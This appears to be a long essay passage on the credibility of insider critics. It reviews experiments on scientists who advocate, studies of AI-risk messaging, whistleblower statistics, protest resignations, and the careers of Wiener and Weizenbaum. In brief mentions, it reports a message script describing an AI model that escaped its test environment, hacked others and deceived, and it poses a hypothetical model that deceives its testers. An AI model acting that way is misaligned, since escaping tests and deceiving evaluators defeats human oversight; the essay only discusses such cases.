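Insider critics usually want to be believed and to see a rule adopted, and scientists have long feared that asking for a rule makes them look like campaigners. John Kotcher of George Mason University and colleagues tested this in 2017 on a national sample of Americans. Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* describes the experiment, in which participants read one of six statements by a climate scientist, ranging from plain information to endorsing a specific policy. The scientist's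 credibility stayed high in five of the six versions, including one in which he asked for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ between the versions.

*Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* (dana1981, 2017) quotes Kotcher's team as concluding that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" for some kinds of advocacy. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports a commentary in which the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the finding but warned colleagues not to take it as permission to say anything. The nuclear exception suggests that readers penalized the scientist more for supporting a policy they disliked than for advocacy itself. If so, an AI researcher should risk little credibility by asking for safety audits but may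 risk more by asking for a halt to training.

Taking a party's side does more damage to trust. In 2020 the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* tested the effect in an experiment with about 3,900 participants. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated American scientists in general as less well informed (a coefficient of −0.13) and less impartial (−0.16), and their trust in Nature fell considerably more. Biden supporters hardly changed their view of scientists.

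Experts can lose trust just by declaring what they care about. In *Values in environmental research*, participants read about a scientist studying BPA, a chemical used in plastics. When the scientist said he valued public health, he lost trust only among readers who shared that value and read that he had found BPA harmful. It seems that even sympathisers became suspicious when his conclusion matched his declared values. When he said he valued economic growth, he lost trust among all readers except those who also favoured growth and read that he had found harm. That exception is the case closest to a builder warning other enthusiasts. But readers who put health first trusted him less even when he found harm, which the theory that listeners reward warnings against the speaker's own interest does not predict.

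A sacrifice does not necessarily change minds either. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) asked 2,856 Americans to read about a climate protest that was either a legal march or civil disobedience ending in arrests. In one version only ordinary citizens took part, in another an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in a third the scientist joined it. The scientist lost no credibility by joining, but neither endorsing nor joining reduced support for oil and gas drilling or increased support for the activists. Readers saw only a short description, with none of the evidence a real scientist might have presented, so the study came close to testing the effect of the sacrifice alone.

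### Warnings about AI

Most experiments on AI warnings vary the message and leave out the speaker. The largest set addresses a complaint from the AI ethics community that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about catastrophic risks, five about present harms or five about benefits, while a control group saw none.

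The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which stayed higher throughout. In the second experiment, people who saw catastrophe headlines did expect present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference was at the edge of significance after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. This is good evidence that individual readers can worry about both kinds of harm. It doesn't settle the complaint as critics usually make it, because legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, while people answering a survey face no such limits.

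However, extinction warnings seem to be weak at winning support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst of all the themes, while jobs and children did best. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a far more receptive audience at Harvard. Among 89 people who answered the survey, the median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject moved most. But they had chosen to attend, and with no comparison group it is impossible to say how much of the change would last or how much came from the occasion.

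The few tests that name speakers have mostly used executives or celebrated scientists. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages to small groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions by turning a dial. The script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as grounds for worrying about catastrophe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practiced deception, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Both conservatives and liberals then found catastrophe much more plausible.

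The comparison was not randomised, because the August groups contained different people and the firm had also changed other parts of the script. Still, it agrees with the result for Lynas, in that a detailed account of an event persuaded people more than a list of famous people who were worried. In the July groups, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared catastrophe, so the messenger may matter less for policy support than campaigners think.

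Only one of the AI experiments randomises the speaker while holding the content constant. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) gave 2,142 Americans a text about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, a negative text lowered people's opinion of that effect by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the journalist. The speaker affected only one of the outcomes measured, the choice of a refrigerator. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists' authority, and neither speaker had anything to lose.

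*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, comes closest to including a former insider. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four readings. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, an AI textbook author; Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Aschenbrenner's text told a vivid story of the near future, while Joy's dealt mostly with technologies other than AI, so any difference in response could come from the writing, the argument or the author's name.

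### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to give people the same AI warning and vary only whether a former insider delivers it. A good one would attribute the same warning to five invented speakers, who would be a serving chief executive, an employee who resigned and gave up shares, an employee who left for a better-paid job at a competitor, a prize-winning scientist, and a professor who had never worked for a company. Comparing the two former employees would isolate the effect of the sacrifice, since both have the same inside knowledge. The experiment should also test texts in which the same speakers reassure the public, because the theory predicts that an executive is more credible when warning than when reassuring.

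The differences are likely to be small, so the experiment would need many participants. Having the customary 80% chance of detecting a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation between two speakers takes about 1,570 people in each group. Testing five speakers with two kinds of text, plus a group that reads nothing, would take roughly 17,000 people, about 60% more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across three experiments. Telling some participants how many of the critic's colleagues had stayed would also show whether people correct for the selection problem or respond the same way to one resignation in a thousand as to one in ten.

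The outcomes measured should include an action, such as writing to a representative. A test of climate messages on 13,000 Americans, summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, found that the messages changed beliefs but did not increase donations to environmental causes.

### Legislators and repeated coverage

Even this experiment would provide little evidence about legislators. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, told some participants that they would later have to discuss the subject of a message. Six arguments changed these participants' opinions more than two did, and whether they liked the speaker made no difference. For participants with less at stake, the speaker mattered more. Legislators who must defend a vote resemble the first group, which would favour an obscure witness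 with good reasons over a famous one. But legislators also quote witnesses to defend bills they already support, and a questionnaire about beliefs would not measure this. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports what local officials thought in 2022 and 2023 surveys but does not test what would change their minds.

A speaker's effect also changes over time. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from a source they distrusted, but later separated the content from the source and accepted more of it. The extra credibility a former insider gains by resigning may fade in a similar way, leaving people to judge the claim without it. Survey participants also read alone, without seeing a company's response to the warning. An availability cascade depends on people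 seeing how others react, so an experiment that isolates each reader removes the process that may have spread Coxon's post.

Researchers would also now struggle to find people who have never heard such a warning. Coxon's post was so widely read that many members of any control group will already have heard the message, and an experiment begun in late 2026 would mostly measure the effect of hearing it again.

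## What statistics on whistleblowers show

Experiments can measure what readers think after a single message, but researchers have had to collect real cases to learn what happens to insiders who speak out and to the organisations they accuse. Most of these cases involve whistleblowers in the strict sense.

### Thirty whistleblowers

A government that wants AI employees to report broken rules needs to know what makes people come forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) studies this using 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Each case took 90 to 180 minutes of reading, mainly interviews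 and press reports, to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the steps of the disclosure and the motives.

Beri and Baker left fields blank rather than guess, so many of their results are ranges. For example, 15 of the 30 people had a postgraduate degree and the education of five more is unknown, so the share is between 50% and 67%.

The typical whistleblower was about 45 and worked for an organisation with more than 10,000 employees. At least 90% were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were executives or mid-level staff. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, at least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Only one clearly sought status, although the sources left this open in ten cases. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each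 case, but the figure for moral motives is still the least reliable in the dataset.

Before they spoke, at least 47% of the whistleblowers had to overcome concern about losing social standing, 43% fear of retaliation and 40% doubt that anyone would act. Half reported first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. In Hirschman's terms, most began with voice rather than exit, and at least 77% disclosed while still employed. The best-known AI critics have more often gone public as they left their jobs.

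Of the 30 whistleblowers, 57–67% suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30%, and at least 13% received death threats. Speaking out damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. With so few cases, chance could shift these shares considerably. For example, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 73% among everyone on the two lists.

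The sample's bias toward famous cases distorts the results more than chance does. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to the lists they used, since anonymous whistleblowers make poorer news stories. They also acknowledge that their sample includes only people whose reports succeeded. It therefore can't show how successful reports differ from failed ones, or how people who report differ from colleagues who keep quiet.

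Their ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office rest on the cases to very different degrees.

| Recommendation | Support in the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the fine | Slight: only four used a procedure that could have paid them |
| 2. Set fines above what companies gain by breaking the law | None; the argument comes from economic theory |
| 3. Prohibit retaliation | Good: most suffered it, and at least 43% had feared it |
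| 4. Offer witness protection where there are threats of violence | Some: four received death threats |
| 5. Accept anonymous tips | Slight: four sought anonymity |
| 6. Guard whistleblowers' identities against hackers | Slight: two of those four lost their anonymity, though not necessarily through hacking |
| 7. Give the office enough staff and money | None; the argument comes from the experience of financial regulators |
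| 8. Publicise the office through press releases and training | None; financial regulators' programmes started slowly |
| 9. Build trust, for example through endorsements by officials | Good: at least 40% had doubted that anybody would act |
| 10. Advise people who are unsure whether to report | Some: many seemed distressed, but this is an impression and not a count |

Recommendations with no support in the cases may still be sound. The evidence for paying whistleblowers, in particular, is stronger elsewhere.

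### Fraud and its penalties

Corporate fraud leaves better records than most wrongdoing, because it ends in lawsuits and fines. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and excluded those that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums, which left 216 cases. They read about 800 articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

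The company's own management or board exposed the fraud in 64 of the 216 cases. Of the other 152, employees exposed the most, 17%. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors 10.5%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, exposed only 7%.

Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever started the chain of events that exposed a fraud. They did not count Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, because the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal had raised concerns before she did. With AI critics, too, it is easy to make the mistake of giving credit based on fame.

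The consequences for employees resemble those in Beri and Baker's sample. The whistleblower stayed unnamed in 37% of the 27 employee cases. Of the named whistleblowers, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

Money seems to make people more willing to accept these consequences. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15–30% of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also had a lower share of frivolous lawsuits than other industries, so the rewards did not lead to a surge in weak cases.

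Protection from retaliation made less visible difference. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened it, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. But auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which could have lowered employees' share even if employees were as active as before. The figures therefore show that stronger protection produced no surge of employees coming forward, but they don't prove that protection is useless.

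A further question is whether whistleblowers change what happens to the guilty. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, obtained 934 complaints from employees who said their companies had punished them for reporting financial misconduct. They matched these with cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice brought against companies. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) gives the main results:

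- Companies paid $30.5 million in penalties when a whistleblower was involved and $8.7 million when none was.
- Employees at fault paid $69.4 million instead of $22.8 million.
- Prison sentences averaged 41.9 months instead of 22.5.

A few enormous penalties can dominate averages like these. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), covered 1978 to 2012 and put the extra penalty on companies at about $77 million. It is also uncertain whether whistleblowers cause larger penalties, because worse frauds may provoke more complaints, and the researchers could not observe whether the SEC used what any particular whistleblower knew.

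Of the 148 whistleblowing cases in the sample, only 13 came before regulators had started to investigate. In the other 135, the whistleblower could only have strengthened an existing investigation. If AI is similar, insiders will help most where an authority that can demand documents is already investigating the company.

All of this evidence comes from cases that regulators chose to pursue. Harry Markopolos warned the SEC five times about Bernard Madoff's fraud, starting in 2000, and by his account nobody listened until it was too late. He became famous because the fraud collapsed. Most whistleblowers whom officials ignore leave no public trace. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Some of the tips must have been worthless, but nobody outside the agency can tell how many.

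### Officials who resign in protest

Insider critics who object to a policy rather than a crime resemble senior officials who resign over a decision more closely than whistleblowers do. *Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck, surveys such resignations in the twentieth century. It counts a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government clearly and under their own name between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976) reports the book's figures in *Book Review*.

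| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned in protest | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who did so | 20% | 41.7% |

Resigning in protest badly damaged the careers of American officials but apparently not those of British ones. Weisband and Franck explained that British ministers sit in Parliament, so a minister who resigns keeps a platform and a political base. Davis (2017), in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, advised Americans hoping to return to high office to leave quietly. AI researchers who can easily find work at a university, a charity or a competitor may be closer to the British position. This makes them more likely to protest, but their protest is weaker evidence of conviction because they have less to lose.

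Shapiro objected that the figures cannot show why protesters failed to return. They may have suffered for speaking out, belonged to a party that then lost power, or become too disillusioned to want another post. The American percentages could also come from very few people, since they would fit a group of 34 protesters, one of whom regained an equal post.

More recent counts usually lack the total number of resignations. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the American watchdog group CREW, lists 72 officials who left in the first months of Donald Trump's second term. CREW says this has no known precedent, but comparing it with Weisband and Franck's 8.7% would require knowing how many officials resigned for other reasons. Twenty-one of the 72 also signed a single joint letter, so the resignations were not all independent decisions.

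Unlike most AI critics, CREW's officials resigned because they believed an order was illegal or broke their oath. This difference matters more than the number of officials. Danielle Sassoon, a federal prosecutor, left after her superiors told her to drop corruption charges against the mayor of New York, and she could point to a duty that the order violated. An official who resigns over a lawful policy they consider unwise has to persuade people that it will turn out badly.

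### Breaches of rules and lawful dangers

Suppose a hospital clerk finds 400 bills to the government for scans that nobody performed. False billing is already against the rules, and the bills and patients' records together prove that the hospital did it. Once an investigator has checked these documents, the clerk's motives hardly matter, so the case can succeed even if the clerk has a grudge.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company knows that a model deceived its testers in 3 trials out of 100, and that managers released it anyway. If no law limits deception in tests, the release was legal. The test record proves only what happened in the laboratory. Serious harm would follow only if the deception continued after release, the company's safeguards missed it, and it did real damage. An official who gives each step an 80% chance would put the risk of serious harm at about 51%, while one who gives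 each step a 30% chance would put it at about 3%, even if both accept the record as genuine.

A leaked document therefore proves less about a future harm than about fraud. It still proves what it contains, but people must judge whether that will lead to harm, so the whistleblower's expertise and interests remain open to attack.

An investigator who receives the hospital's bills can demand more documents and ask a court for penalties, and ignoring the bills could end the investigator's career. But an official who receives the AI researcher's record may have no power to demand anything and no offence to charge. That official can ask the company to change voluntarily, publicise the problem or press for a new law, which requires many other people to agree. If a restriction follows and no disaster happens, the company can say that there was never any danger. The official cannot prove otherwise,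 because the result would look the same whether the restriction had prevented a disaster or had been unnecessary.

Rewards and legal protection also usually depend on whether the reported conduct is illegal. Under a scheme like the SEC's, which pays 10–30% of the penalty, a $50 million fine would earn a whistleblower $5 million to $15 million. If no law was broken, there would be no fine and therefore no reward. Protections against retaliation usually cover reports of suspected violations, although some legislators have begun to write broader statutes for AI. Beri and Baker point out that even where AI rules exist, employees may struggle to tell whether a system counts as high-risk before anyone has used it, which is one reason for their tenth recommendation.

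People who warn of future harm are also more likely to become famous if the harm occurs. David Lochridge, one of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample, warned in 2018 that OceanGate's submersible, Titan, was unsafe. OceanGate, his employer, dismissed him, and in 2023 Titan imploded with five people on board. Engineers whose predicted disasters never happened rarely appear on lists of notable whistleblowers, so such lists make people who give warnings look more reliable than they are.

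Some AI complaints do concern breaches of the law. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2018 discrimination complaint against Facebook alleging that its tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. Critics from the AI ethics community, who work on existing harms, can sometimes rely on laws such as those against discrimination, while critics who fear losing control of AI seldom can.

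A company's broken promise can also count as a breach. If the company tells customers that it tests every model for deception and then skips the test, an employee can prove the statement false without predicting any harm. If a law required the test, officials could also pursue the violation, and the employee's warning would be ordinary evidence that the company had broken a rule.

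## Wiener, Weizenbaum and Winograd in the historical record

Norbert Wiener, Joseph Weizenbaum and Terry Winograd, who wrote one of the most admired language programs of the early 1970s, objected to research that broke no laws or rules. Their secure university posts protected them from most of the retaliation that whistleblowers suffer. Their letters, books and programs survive, and enough time has passed to see what effect their objections had.

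### Wiener and the money he refused

When Wiener refused in 1947 to give missile engineers a paper they wanted, he told them they could request it from the government body that owned it. He admitted that he could protest only for form's sake, but he was glad the paper was hard to find, because the request let him raise the moral question in public. He also drew other scientists' attention to his letter so that they could decide how to respond to similar requests. The same month, he made national news by cancelling a talk at a symposium on high-speed calculating machines because the military was funding the event, as Strand recounts in *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*.

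Even a sympathiser, Fenwick (1947), called Wiener's refusal honourable but "of limited utility" in *Pure Science*, a column for the Trotskyist newspaper Labor Action. In 1949 Wiener published his wartime work on prediction as a book, which probably included the paper the company wanted.

The American military went on to pay for most AI research. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described how this began in his 1988 *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who sat on an Air Force advisory board, argued that the military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them. The Defense Department's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) offered him an office to run and a budget. ARPA hardly consulted the scientific establishment, and McCarthy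 thought AI would have developed much more slowly if its founders had needed to win over committees of physicists, mathematicians and psychologists. Wiener's reputation was greatest among those scientists, so it gave him no influence over this funding.

By 1975 ARPA had spent more than $50 million on AI and was providing perhaps three-quarters of the field's funding. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces the growth of AI largely to public money, most of it from the Defense Department.

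Wiener had little influence on the researchers either. McCarthy recalled that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, Wiener's science of communication and control. He thought its emphasis on analogue feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced him. McCarthy's reasons were technical and had nothing to do with missiles, but they distanced AI's founders from the pioneer most worried about where such machines would lead.

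In 1949 a large industrial company asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control equipment. He was sure of the technical answer, a small, cheap, fast computer that could read instruments, move machinery and check the result, but he expected it to lead to factories without employees. He turned the company down and wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, explained that other people would soon suggest the same machines to industry whatever he did, so he proposed that the union enter the business first and keep the profits for workers. If Reuther preferred to suppress the technology, Wiener would support that too, and he wanted no payment in either case.

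Few early warnings made such a definite proposal to an organisation so able to act on it. Yet according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Wiener's approaches to the unions never produced the joint planning he wanted. His forecasts were also partly wrong. He expected a crisis within ten to twenty years, or mass unemployment within two years if a war forced industry to replace mobilised workers. The Korean War began the following summer, and American unemployment fell. From the 1960s onwards, more than a million factory workers did lose their jobs to automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, but automation's effect on overall unemployment seems to have been much smaller than Wiener feared.

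Wiener's most durable warning, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), was that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they need to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want. He started from checkers programs that improved by studying their past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. He argued that people might in principle be able to understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps not in time to matter. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that nobody is buying the bottles. He also warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted.

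AI safety researchers now quote this warning as an early statement of their central problem. Wiener offered no method for solving it in 1960, and no research field formed around it until the 2000s. Despite his refusals, the US government awarded him the National Medal of Science in 1964, according to the biographical note in his *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

### What ELIZA did

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in an MIT research programme funded by the Defense Department. In the conversation he published in 1966, a woman typed that men were all alike. The word "alike" triggered a stock question, "In what way". She answered that they were always "bugging us about something or other", and "always" triggered a request for a specific example. When she wrote "my boyfriend made me come here", the program switched the pronouns and replied "Your boyfriend made you come here".

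ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, chose the one with the highest rank, split the sentence around it and fitted some of the pieces into a template, changing "my" to "your". If it found no keyword, it used a phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. The keywords and templates were stored in a separate script. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who followed Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant, so the program needed no knowledge of the world.

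People's reactions to ELIZA shocked Weizenbaum. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, users wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automating therapy, and people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). The habit of reading understanding into a computer's words later became known as the ELIZA effect.

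Recent archival work suggests that the usual account, in which these reactions turned a builder into a critic, is too simple. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) discusses a 1962 article by Weizenbaum on a simple strategy for the board game gomoku, or five-in-a-row. Weizenbaum opened the article by remarking that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people, and that one could measure success by multiplying the share of observers fooled by the time they stayed fooled. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people misinterpret machines, with DOCTOR as a demonstration. Shrager's best evidence is an outline in the MIT archives, signed by Weizenbaum, which proposes experiments that he never ran on people who feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they meant.

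The original ELIZA program was also missing for more than fifty years, and most people knew it through copies in other programming languages. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got it working again from a printout in Weizenbaum's papers, on a restored version of MIT's 1960s operating system. Berry and his collaborators have identified at least five major versions, and the later ones could hold several scripts at once and do calculations as well as chat. This fits Shrager's view of ELIZA as a research tool under development. It doesn't establish what Weizenbaum intended at the start, though, and he gave interviewers a less high-minded account, telling one of them, "I took all my tricks, put them in a bundle".

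If Shrager is right, the public knew Weizenbaum as ELIZA's inventor and thought he had turned against AI, while AI researchers who had read his articles already knew he had a low opinion of their field. According to the theory of biased advice, those researchers had less reason to be persuaded when he attacked the field again.

### Decisions that computers should not make

Readers often take *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) for an argument that computers cannot think. Weizenbaum wrote in it that he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. His argument runs differently:

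1. Intelligence depends on experience, and a computer would learn about the world in a different way from a human being.
2. However intelligent it became, its intelligence would therefore be alien to ours on some human matters.
3. It might still reach correct verdicts in court or in psychiatry, but always on grounds that no human being should be willing to accept.
4. People should therefore not give it such tasks, even if it does them well.

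The last step depends on a distinction between deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes judgement and makes somebody responsible. Weizenbaum had already argued in 1972 that when a machine gives the answer, nobody is responsible for it and nobody has a basis for challenging it.

Weizenbaum extended the criticism to scientists. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his example from the Vietnam War, in which scientists who wanted to stop carpet bombing did not think a moral objection would be enough and proposed the widespread use of land mines instead. Weizenbaum complained that people who treat every question as technical end up improving the means to an end they ought to reject.

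Weizenbaum's argument depends on whether it can be wrong to accept a decision from a computer even when the decision is correct. Suppose a program predicted more accurately than judges which prisoners would commit another crime. Someone who cares only about results would use it. Weizenbaum would say that a prisoner is owed a decision by a person who can understand his case and answer for the outcome. The argument seems strong for courts, whose authority depends on giving reasons. It is weaker in medicine, where most patients mainly want to get better, and Weizenbaum had no general rule for deciding which tasks computers should not do. Its great advantage is that it does not depend on computers performing badly, so the progress of AI since 1976 has not refuted it.

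### McCarthy's review and Weizenbaum's reply

McCarthy, who then ran Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in *An Unreasonable Book*. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that McCarthy repeatedly traced his positions to the politics of the "new left" and warned outsiders that a struggle over jobs and tenure at MIT had motivated the book. Weizenbaum compared the first charge to calling someone a "commie" and called the second indecent. He also responded to McCarthy's account of the book's claims.

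| McCarthy's reading, as Weizenbaum reported it | Weizenbaum's reply |
|---|---|
| Computers cannot reason as powerfully as people | He had set no limit on their intelligence, and had called it alien |
| If a program could cure psychiatric patients, only politics could explain an objection | Lobotomy also "cures"; therapy by machine would lead patients to see themselves as objects |
| If a problem resists solution for twenty years, researchers should give up | He had written that present ignorance cannot prove a task impossible |
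| The Defense Department pays for speech recognition in order to listen to telephone calls | The sponsor's aim was an automated battlefield; eavesdropping was a use he himself expected |
| His moral principles would need a priesthood to apply them | People do not need experts to tell them what is right |

Weizenbaum was more convincing than McCarthy about what he had written, since he could quote the pages. His argument about therapy was weaker. This was the hardest case McCarthy raised, because withholding a program that made suffering people well would also do harm. Weizenbaum answered that machine therapy would do unacceptable damage to humanity's image of itself, but he stated this as a belief and gave no evidence for it. He also made personal remarks, mocking McCarthy's "God-like humility".

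Mistrust between McCarthy and Weizenbaum went beyond the book. Weizenbaum had quoted an internal memo without naming its author, and said he had permission to quote it on that condition. McCarthy's copy of the reply ends with a message to Edward Fredkin, the MIT computer scientist who had written the memo. McCarthy remembered Fredkin telling him that Weizenbaum had simply announced he would quote it, and asked what Fredkin recalled.

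Weizenbaum's standing as a builder should have made his warning hard to dismiss. The theory of whistleblowing suggests that McCarthy's line of attack mattered because the quickest way to dismiss the warning was to recast Weizenbaum as a member of a known opposing camp, whose criticism was predictable. Some readers who shared his concerns also thought his harsh remarks about individual AI researchers obscured those concerns.

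Weizenbaum's book hurt his friendships more than his finances. His 1963 programming tools had owed a good deal to the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, whom he thanked for their generous advice. Colby went on to champion the computer therapy that Weizenbaum condemned, and Weizenbaum called a claim by Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck a "bit of nonsense" in The New York Review of Books (1983). The historian Loeb, working from Weizenbaum's letters to the technology critic Lewis Mumford, found that Weizenbaum felt lonely in his role but belonged to a community of critics and was less isolated than his reputation as a heretic suggests.

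### Did he cut the money for speech recognition?

If Weizenbaum affected funding, it was most likely through his attack on speech recognition. ARPA started a programme in 1971 to build computers that understood continuous speech. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that its sponsor saw it as a long step towards a fully automated battlefield. The programme ended in 1976, the year the book came out.

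The dates are less suggestive than they first appear, because ARPA had planned the programme for five years, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, and so it ended on schedule. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the official targets that year. The usual explanation for why ARPA did not continue, repeated in *AI winter*, is that the agency was frustrated with the results. Both accounts can be true, because a system could recognise about a thousand words in a demonstration and still be of no use to soldiers.

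Speech research was under pressure before the book appeared. At Easter 1975 Licklider, who was again running ARPA's computing office, wrote to the researchers he funded about the demands of a new director, George Heilmeier. Heilmeier wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed each project and would put money into it. People in the department had told him that they had got little or nothing from AI. He had been unenthusiastic about speech understanding and had only just accepted it as a goal, if the military had a clear use for it. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* treats Heilmeier as the first prominent example of a director who interpreted military usefulness narrowly.

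None of the objections that Licklider passed on was moral, and Weizenbaum does not appear in them. Weizenbaum had been publishing criticism since 1972, early enough to have influenced ARPA's 1976 decision, and his name might yet turn up in ARPA's files on it. But the known reasons for the decision run counter to his argument, since he opposed the research because he thought the military would use it, and ARPA's director doubted that the military would.

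Heilmeier's priorities suggest that Weizenbaum was right to worry about eavesdropping. They included getting computers to read Morse code through interference and to pick out key words in a stream of speech, both useful for monitoring other people's communications. Weizenbaum had cited an August 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States. He thought the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet recognise speech. DARPA resumed funding speech research in the 1980s.

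### What lasted

Weizenbaum's ideas lasted better outside AI than inside it. The philosopher Walter Maner began using the term "computer ethics" in the mid-1970s, after noticing in his medical ethics classes that computers made some old problems harder. He designed a course and distributed teaching materials. In 1985 the philosopher Deborah Johnson published the textbook *Computer Ethics*, and the philosopher James Moor wrote an influential essay defining the field. Computer ethics now has its own courses, journals and conferences.

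It is harder to credit Weizenbaum with starting computer ethics. Maner came to the field through medicine, and the main American association of computer scientists had a code of conduct before Weizenbaum's book appeared. The book gave early teachers a moral argument by a famous programmer, which may have persuaded students that the subject was not just a philosophers' complaint. The International Society for Ethics and Information Technology credits Weizenbaum with helping to shape the field, and in 2008 it created an award in his name, which both Johnson and Moor have won. The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum, another winner, has argued that Wiener founded computer ethics in 1950, but for decades hardly anyone in the field thought of Wiener that way, so the credit came long after any influence he had.

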